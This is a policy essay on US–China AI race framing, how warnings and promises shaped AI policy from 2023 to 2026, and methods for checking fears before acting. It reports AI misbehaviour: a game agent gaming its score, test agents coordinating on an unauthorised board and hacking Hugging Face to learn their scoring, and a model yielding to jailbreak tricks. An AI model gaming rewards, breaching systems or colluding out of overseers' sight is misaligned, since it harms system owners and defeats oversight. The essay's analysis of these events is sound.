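The best evidence that China is racing to AGI comes from company statements. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. The American race is also mainly between companies, so a Chinese race could begin the same way, without a national plan. Still, the evidence shows fairly well that Chinese leaders have not publicly committed themselves to such a race, though American officials often assume they have.

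Accounts from the second half of 2026 reach similar conclusions. Turbov (2026), writing in July, says Washington measures AI leadership by computing power, company values and test scores, while Beijing measures it by how deeply AI has entered public services and industry. Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the nuclear arms race involved much more secrecy and tighter control of technology. These outside assessments can't rule out a well-hidden Chinese programme.

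Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that China is still competing hard, both to innovate and to get others to use its technology. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots and dominates the supply of open-source AI models. On this view, the United States is preparing for the wrong contest. Anyone who follows Belfield's advice to check whether a rival is really racing therefore also needs to check what the rival is racing towards.

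Describing AI development as a race could also help cause one. After the Action Plan appeared in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Chinese officials who read that the United States wants global dominance have good reason to prepare for a race, just as American officials did when they read China's plan in 2017.

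### Why Anthropic wants a larger lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the opposing case. It argues that, whether or not China wants superintelligence, AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of military power and let governments repress people on a new scale. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and control everyone else, and AI could do much of that work.

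China's security agencies have already used facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang, where they monitor and detain members of ethnic minorities. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military buys AI from commercial developers and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A plan about economic growth doesn't make these uses less dangerous. They are a more direct argument for keeping some technology from China's military than for an American sprint to AGI.

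Anthropic also argues that a larger lead would be safer. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying its models, and it is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese labs are only a few months behind. In a close race, it argues, companies would be under more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would be more reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are already less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In one government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

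The claim about close races fits Armstrong's model, in which the highest safety level a leader can maintain is D/e, its lead divided by its rival's enmity. But measures that increase the lead can also increase the enmity. If D is 0.1 and China's e is 0.4, the highest level is 0.25. If chip controls then double the lead to 0.2, and talk of American dominance doubles China's enmity to 0.8, it is still 0.25. Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. This is unlikely to reassure Beijing, since Anthropic also aims, in the same paper, to keep China a year or two behind.

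The leading country also has to want to use its lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also warn that a rival might start a war to avoid falling permanently behind.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, since Chinese labs compete with it and, it says, copy its models. That is a reason to check its figures. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about companies' commercial interests doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, just as the Air Force's interest in new missiles didn't show that the Soviets had none. In its paper, Anthropic shares his concern that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won.

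### The order Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the ceremony. The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) says the order set out a voluntary framework for companies to show new models to the government before releasing them. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) says the order would also have directed agencies to use AI to strengthen the government's own networks.

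Trump gave competition with China as his reason for calling off the order. Fortune's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he disliked parts of the text and worried that it could weaken America's advantage. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

Trump may have postponed the ceremony for reasons other than protecting America's lead. People familiar with the order weren't entirely sure why he did it, but they told Nextgov that several technology executives couldn't attend. He may have preferred to cite America's lead rather than say that his guests weren't coming. Companies had also seen the plans in advance and may have objected for reasons of their own.

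The race argument may have delayed and softened the order, but it didn't stop it. Trump signed a version in private by 2 June, less than two weeks later. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, quotes a CNBC reporter who called it a "slightly weaker version" of what people had expected. The order could be weaker than the draft and still go well beyond the administration's earlier policy.

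Comparing the two texts would provide better evidence than Trump's remarks. If he removed the parts most likely to delay American releases, that would support his explanation. If he signed almost the same text after the fuss about the ceremony had passed, the executives' absence would look like a more important reason. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to think that fear of losing the lead influenced the decision, but not that it was the only cause.

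The worry about speed was probably exaggerated. Anthropic estimated that month that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. The review was voluntary, and its 30 days would use up only part of that lead, or perhaps none of it, because a company can keep developing its next model while officials examine the last one.

Anthropic's theory is that a country well ahead in AI can take the time to be careful. Trump's reasoning poses a problem for this theory because he treated being ahead as a reason to avoid rules. A leader who thinks this way will find a reason to hurry whether the lead is small enough to lose or large enough to be worth protecting.

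The argument about losing to China returned in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He was turning down a request that Altman supported with the same argument OpenAI had used the year before to ask the government for help. Trump and his allies also dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

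Yet senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by early October Trump had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies, but still rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Fear of losing to China had not kept his administration from adopting voluntary safety measures at home, but he would not consider slowing down together with China.

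## How warnings of danger and promises of benefit moved AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments' public statements about AI went from alarmed to enthusiastic and partly back again. Policy changed less than the statements did, and sometimes for other reasons. Warnings of danger or promises of benefit may have influenced officials, but an incident in which an AI system broke its limits or a demonstration of a new model's abilities may have done so too. The order of events and the reasons officials gave offer some clues about what influenced them. It also matters whether they passed a binding rule or accepted a nonbinding commitment.

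### The extinction statement and Bletchley

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. It proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about policy could still sign it.

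Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The statement may have helped prompt the summit, but Sunak's government had begun to act before the statement was published. In April, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the government had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models.

Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and heard cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had given him more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, two days before the summit. The film is very unlikely to have been decisive, because the White House was already working with AI companies on safety promises before it opened.

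At Bletchley Park in November, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, counts 28 signatories. Several governments and leading companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to do the testing. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI risks. None of this legally bound any company, and Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate. Biden's order created the main binding American requirement, that developers report their safety tests, but Trump revoked the order 15 months later.

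### Paris and the turn to opportunity

In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Other leaders also stressed the benefits. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Union said it aimed to mobilise €200 billion. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance had criticised excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement said too little about national security and how global governance would work.

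The practical changes were smaller than the change in tone. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute three days after the summit, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both kept testing models. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI in the week of Vance's speech, but the reason it gave was that it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's AI Act stayed in force, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August.

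The new tone likely came from Trump's election, the DeepSeek shock two weeks before the summit and competition for investment. It did not come from any discovery that AI was safer, and models had become more capable since Bletchley.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in the same direction. MeriTalk notes that the summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

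### Sacks, Clark and "appropriate fear"

In Paris, Vance had also told governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules might protect the company rather than the public. Eight months later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking such rules to protect itself.

Sacks was responding to a speech by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes, but Clark says that when people turn on the light with AI, they find "true creatures".

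Clark's evidence includes a program that he and Amodei described in 2016, which they had trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because it could collect more points by hitting the same targets repeatedly. Clark thinks chatbots have the same problem, because developers reward them for something that only roughly matches what people want. He adds that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of recognising its own situation, and that AI tools were already writing some of the code for their successors.

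These are good reasons to worry that developers may not get the behaviour they intended. Calling a model a creature also encourages people to imagine that it has a hidden will. Clark says his argument depends only on developers' inability to fully explain or predict models, not on whether models are conscious, but a listener who remembers the word "creature" may miss that qualification.

Clark says he is optimistic about controlling AI but also "deeply afraid", because success isn't certain. In the terms of research on fear appeals, he gives frightened listeners something to do, which is mostly to demand openness from companies. He says people anxious about jobs should force companies to share economic data, and people anxious about models with the wrong goals should force companies to publish details.

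The day after Clark published the speech, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

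The quarrel had a practical background. Two weeks earlier California had adopted SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Anthropic had endorsed.

### How to test the capture charge

Safety rules can help a large company compete with smaller ones because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If a law costs each company $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on complying, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. An established company might therefore support the law even if the danger were imaginary.

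SB 53 doesn't fit this pattern well. Its main requirements apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The same $10 million would be less than 2% of that revenue. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are mostly exempt. But Sacks was complaining about state laws in general, and other laws could have lower thresholds.

The timing of a warning is also relevant. Clark and Amodei published the boat example more than four years before they had a company with a reputation for safety to promote, so they probably did not invent the worry to sell Anthropic's models, although they could still have exaggerated it later.

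The best evidence of a company's sincerity would be how it acts when its warnings conflict with its interests. A sincere company should support rules that burden it more than its rivals, keep its promises when it falls behind, and give the same reasons in private as in public. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it supported binding rules on itself but in 2026 weakened its promise to pause. Its support for chip controls is weak evidence of sincerity because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

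The same tests apply to the accusers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* points out that Sacks is a venture capitalist. Investors in AI start-ups can gain from lighter rules, though that doesn't make him wrong either.

### Mythos: a danger officials could check

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning that AI could do civilisation-scale damage. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Federal policy did not visibly change, and in New Delhi the next month Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

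In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company said it could not safely release it to the public. The company gave access to a small group that included the US government and people who maintain widely used software. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, members of an administration that had seemed opposed to restrictions responded by saying that some regulation might be prudent.

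Several measures followed within about two months:

- CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as the newsletter Superintelligence reported.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would start talks on keeping such models away from "nonstate actors".
- Trump signed a version of the order on voluntary pre-release checks that he had postponed in May.

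In Britain, NHS England moved to lock down hundreds of public code repositories, citing Mythos by name.

Anthropic gave the warning in both January and April, and the administration distrusted it, so its persuasiveness can't explain the change. By April, officials could test a model instead of weighing an argument. The warning was probably also easier to accept because Anthropic stressed that the model was too dangerous to release and because hacking was already a familiar threat.

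The response also matched what Mythos had demonstrated. The American measures mainly concerned cybersecurity and misuse, and the talks with China were supposed to keep powerful models from third parties. Neither the measures nor the talks dealt directly with Clark's worry that developers might lose control of their own systems.

Officials changed the policy but kept the optimistic framing. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), praises Trump for removing Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". A reader could easily miss that the new order revived a weaker, voluntary form of government scrutiny.

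In China, the same demonstration encouraged both caution and competition, since proof that a technology is dangerous can make a rival want it more. Another ChinaFile contributor reports that Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and didn't get it, and that the country's security companies worried about having nothing comparable. Zhou Hongyi, who founded one of those companies, said that using AI agents to build new offensive and defensive systems would decide the winners and losers.

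### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The incident was an example of what Clark had described, since the agents pursued a score in a way their developer did not intend. OpenAI called it a warning shot. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

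The incident produced no new federal rule that summer. On 2 September, G20 governments meeting in North Carolina issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens by describing AI's promise for productivity and growth. The break-in had its main effect later, when people used it to support their arguments. Amodei cited it when he called for a slowdown, and California sued OpenAI over it in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Because the suit relies on existing law, it could lead to binding consequences without action by Congress.

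### The September call to slow down

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. The New Indian Express's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) presents Coxon's resignation as the trigger. It also mentions a petition to the US government that Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed.

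Amodei (2026) gave different reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as those at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In his account, a capability and an incident prompted his warning, though Coxon's resignation may have affected when he published.

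He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They might need the government's help, because competitors who coordinate can break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

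Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The plan would not stop companies from training models.

Amodei says the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models offer far more to learn from. This is a good argument about technical research, but he also wants time for the public to debate AI and have a say in it, and people could have used a pause in 2023 for that.

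Trump rejected the call the next day. He blamed "negative" forces for bringing up "things that won't happen" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China. He also expected AI to do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress wouldn't lead on regulating AI safety. Both men still said they wanted guardrails.

AI will almost certainly do a lot of good, but companies may still need to slow down, just as a drug that helps most patients may still need a warning label. Trump may have been thinking of extinction when he made his claim about things that won't happen, but the claim couldn't apply to the break-in, which had already happened.

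### Was the alarm irresponsible?

In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the September debate "absurd and irresponsible". He thinks AI leaders treat every worrying event as confirmation of what they already believe, and frighten people who have no time to check. He notes that the Hugging Face incident did little harm and that the usual routes to catastrophe have obstacles: biological weapons are hard to make, nuclear launches need several people to cooperate, and large banks keep backups disconnected from the internet.

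Sharp also points to earlier alarms. In 2019 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI thought that GPT-2, a primitive model by today's standards, might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI later released it in full without any disaster. That is a fair reason to discount warnings from the same people somewhat. But Amodei also leads the company that made Mythos, and that model really could find security flaws.

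Sharp's practical objections work better against claims about extinction than against Amodei's immediate worry. Disconnected backups would help banks recover from an attack but wouldn't stop one. Sharp calls the leaders' fears "vague and unfalsifiable", but Amodei gave a latest date for this one, September 2027. Evaluators could test in a closed network whether agents are approaching the ability Amodei described.

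Other critics were more worried about who would control the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still doesn't want him to have so much power over the outcome.

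Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's own statements, because he gave up his job and attacked the company. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warnings of existential risk in Anthropic's leaked share prospectus are weaker evidence, because companies must tell investors about serious risks and their lawyers have good reason to include too many.

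Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, turns the charge of self-interest back on supporters of faster AI development. He calls the claim that any slowdown would hand victory to China a "self-serving con" and says the loudest of these supporters have money at stake. Hyams also has a position to defend, since he sits on the board of a political group that supports AI guardrails.

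### Fear-mongering, as seen from China

Chinese officials also complained about fear-mongering in September, after Amodei said that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. He meant fear of China, whereas Sacks had used the same word a year earlier about fear of the technology.

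Chen (2026) collects similar views in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, written for the
Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University, argues that Americans worry so much about China catching up that they neglect safety and long-term risks. He adds that the United States should not use AI governance to lock in its advantage. The newspaper itself argues that naming a winner wouldn't make shared risks disappear.

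That argument is sound, and it resembles many Americans' criticism of the race frame. It also suits the Chinese government, which wants fewer restrictions on its access to chips. The article says little about dangers from China's own models, but Chinese leaders also fear the technology. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued that month that AI threatened Communist Party rule and called for tighter control. An American who wants to keep AI under human control and a minister who wants to keep it under party control could both support testing, but they may want to test for different things.

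### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

- Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
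- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The incidents visibly influenced the text. It says that companies should make sure their models don't hack into or access systems in unintended ways, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed such cases. Amodei's essay may have influenced it too, since outside evaluation was the first step of his plan. But a visiting auditor has less access than an evaluator who works inside the company every day, and the signatories did not agree to slow down.

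Officials did not say that fear had changed their minds. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called the agreement "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence. This suggests that the companies had a commercial reason to sign, because frightened customers and voters could cost them more than an audit would.

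On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, but it gave a positive connotation to a term that many researchers associate with losing control of AI.

A few days earlier, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Like the 1963 hotline between the US and the Soviet Union, the new one would require neither side to give anything up.

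### Promises and laws

The Accord mentions that governments may eventually want to turn its measures into law, and the White House has considered doing so. Until then, companies' commitments under the Accord are not legally binding. The table separates the main measures. The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Measure | What developers of advanced models do | Status |
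|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report safety tests to the government | Binding until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Document their models, and reduce serious risks from the most capable ones | Binding since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days | Binding since January 2026 |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Give the government up to 30 days to assess new models | Voluntary |
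| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |

The federal responses to Mythos and to the September debate were both voluntary. The binding rules still in force came from legislatures that had started work before either. The European Commission first proposed the AI Act in 2021, and California adopted SB 53 exactly a year before the Accord. Alarm seems to have sped up voluntary commitments more than laws, partly because a president can arrange a signing ceremony in weeks while a legislature may need years to pass a law, and partly because the Trump administration opposed new rules throughout. In December 2025, it issued an order against what it considered a costly patchwork of state laws.

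Voluntary measures can still change what companies do if someone checks that they comply. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may have to start before they know which standards to apply.

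In November Amodei asked for legislation. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs. This criticism comes from the opposite side to Sharp's. It identifies a gap in Amodei's argument, because a speed limit helps only if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safe.

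On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of incidents. Like Sunak three years earlier, he responded to a new capability by proposing international talks first. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before it.

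Senator Bernie Sanders went further in an early December speech, declaring AI a "national emergency", according to a RealClearPolitics headline. He used the language of securitization but presented AI itself, rather than China, as the threat. The declaration had no legal force because a senator can't give the government emergency powers. Newsweek reported that he again urged a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A bill he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September would make both binding, but Congress had not passed it.

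## Ways to check a fear or a hope before acting on it

An official or executive who hears both Amodei's warnings and Trump's reassurances about AI may already feel frightened or confident when deciding what to do. Before acting, they can calm down, compare the plan with earlier ones, ask for a second opinion or rehearse the decision. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

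### Calming the emotion

People can make a fear less intense by imagining the situation as far away in time or space, a technique called distancing. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* reports three preregistered studies of distancing, with 1,483 participants in total. In one study, 470 Americans chose between safe and risky plans, such as one that would certainly save some jobs and one that might save all of them or none. Before choosing, some imagined the situation happening right in front of them, while others imagined it long ago, far in the future or in a distant country.

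Among people who imagined the situation close by, the more fearful tended to prefer the safe plan, while among those who imagined it far away, the more fearful leaned towards the risky one. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but neither tendency was significant on its own. The study is therefore better evidence that distance weakens the link between fear and caution than that distance reverses it.

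In another of the studies, 643 people thought about something in the COVID-19 pandemic that frightened or angered them. Some described it as if it were happening to them now, while others pictured their own lives ten years later. Picturing the later time made no detectable difference to their choices between plans, but it did make them more optimistic about their own futures, apparently by reducing their fear. That is a drawback if the danger is real. A manager who fears a model because it failed a test needs someone to explain the result, and feeling calmer won't help.

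Distancing is one form of reappraisal, in which people reinterpret a situation to change how they feel about it. Eran Halperin and colleagues tested reappraisal on Jewish Israelis in *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?*. They taught some participants to look at upsetting pictures coldly and with detachment, as a scientist would. They then tried to make everyone angry with a four-minute presentation about rocket attacks and a kidnapping. The trained participants felt less anger towards Palestinians and supported conciliatory policies more than the others did.

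That experiment had only 39 participants. In a second one, with 60 participants, the researchers trained half of them before the Palestinians' 2011 bid for United Nations membership, and sent that half three text messages during the week as reminders to use the technique. The trained half was more conciliatory than the other half a week later, and still was after five months. The researchers called their findings "preliminary yet provocative", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reappraisal Defuses Strong Emotional Responses to Israel-Palestine Conflict*.

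*Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia* (Hurtado-Parrado, Sierra-Puentes and colleagues, 2019) repeated the first experiment with 108 students in Colombia, in the week before the 2016 referendum on peace with the FARC guerrillas. The results partly supported the earlier findings. The training lowered both anger and fear, and raised support for conciliatory statements from 4.56 to 4.88 on a six-point scale, but made no detectable difference to support for aggressive ones.

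Reappraisal can also fail. *Can Emotion Regulation Affect Aggressive Responses?* found that it seemed to increase disgust, anger and shame about the Russia-Ukraine war among people with no training in it and no personal involvement in the war. Reappraisal also takes time and effort, and *Managing emotions in the age of political polarization* warns that people may be unable to do it when they are very agitated. Executives would therefore do better to practise it before a crisis.

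### Correcting optimism

Most planners estimate how long a project will take by thinking through its parts. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* calls this the "inside view" and notes that most projects planned this way go over budget. Reference-class forecasting starts from the outside instead:

1. The planners find a group of similar projects that have already finished.
2. They record how far each one missed its original forecast.
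3. They adjust their own forecast to match that record.

Suppose eight out of ten similar projects overran their budgets by 50% or less. A team with a £100 million plan that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should ask for £150 million. If the team argues that its project is special and needs a smaller increase, it may bring back the optimism this method is meant to remove.

Britain made the method mandatory for major projects in 2003. Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* points out that its inventors meant it to correct honest mistakes, but politics also affects public projects. Planners who want a project approved can choose comparisons that make it look good. Evidence on the method's accuracy is mixed, and a test on Icelandic road projects was inconclusive.

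The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost £320 million. An early forecast using this method, based on similar projects, put the budget needed for an 80% chance of avoiding an overrun at about £400 million. The city eventually spent £776 million on a different route that was shorter than planned. The comparison isn't exact, but the adjustment was in the right direction and probably far too small.

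An AI lab could use the method to forecast delays, because it has plenty of finished projects to learn from. It could also check how often its leaders' predictions about safety came true, such as Brockman's prediction in 2018 that OpenAI would solve safety within three years. But it can't forecast the chance of a catastrophe this way, because there is no set of past AI catastrophes to count.

A team can run a premortem without any records. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) tells teams to assume their project has already failed and to come up with plausible reasons. This makes it easier for people with doubts to speak, because everyone has been asked to find faults. It might have helped Nokia's middle managers report bad test results, though probably not if the executives who shouted at them were in the room.

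In *The premortem*, Collins describes an experiment in which Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. This helps only if people were too confident to begin with. Klein cites research from 1989 as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. But that research measured how many reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were right.

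When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem. A lab could likewise list dangers, propose a safeguard for each and feel reassured before anyone has tested the safeguards.

### When a second opinion increases alarm

Belfield advises people to check that a rival is really racing before they join in. One way to check is an independent review, in which outside experts see the same evidence as the official analysts and write their own estimate. The two groups then compare drafts and argue about the differences.

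American intelligence agencies had good reason to try this in the 1970s. They had overestimated Soviet missiles around 1960, then underestimated them. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. A board of presidential advisers thought the official estimates were still too low and asked for an outside review. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

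Three outside panels, known together as Team B, took part. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the two panels on technical questions had contributed constructively. The third, on Soviet objectives, was much less useful because its members all came from one side of the debate, which the committee said had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to argue with prestigious outsiders, and someone leaked details to the press.

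Team B's panel on objectives concluded that within ten years the Soviets might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly. Team B forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. According to the CIA's history, virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, and its corrections on specific points always made the threat look bigger. Team B even found it ominous that nobody had seen evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines. This is close to paranoia as defined earlier, because the lack of evidence increased the suspicion.

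The CIA has an interest in this verdict because the review targeted its work, though anyone can check the number of bombers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) is more sympathetic to Team B and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B complained about, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He argued that a review meant to explain why estimates had been too low needed people who disagreed with those estimates, just as a review in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap.

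Moynihan's argument is a good reason to include dissenters, but a panel of only dissenters can't show whether the evidence supports them or the people they criticise. The Senate committee recommended panels with a broad range of views, and estimates that state their assumptions, evidence and reasoning. Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, according to the CIA's history, but the public learned its conclusions from leaks, without the opposing arguments.

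### Rehearsing a race

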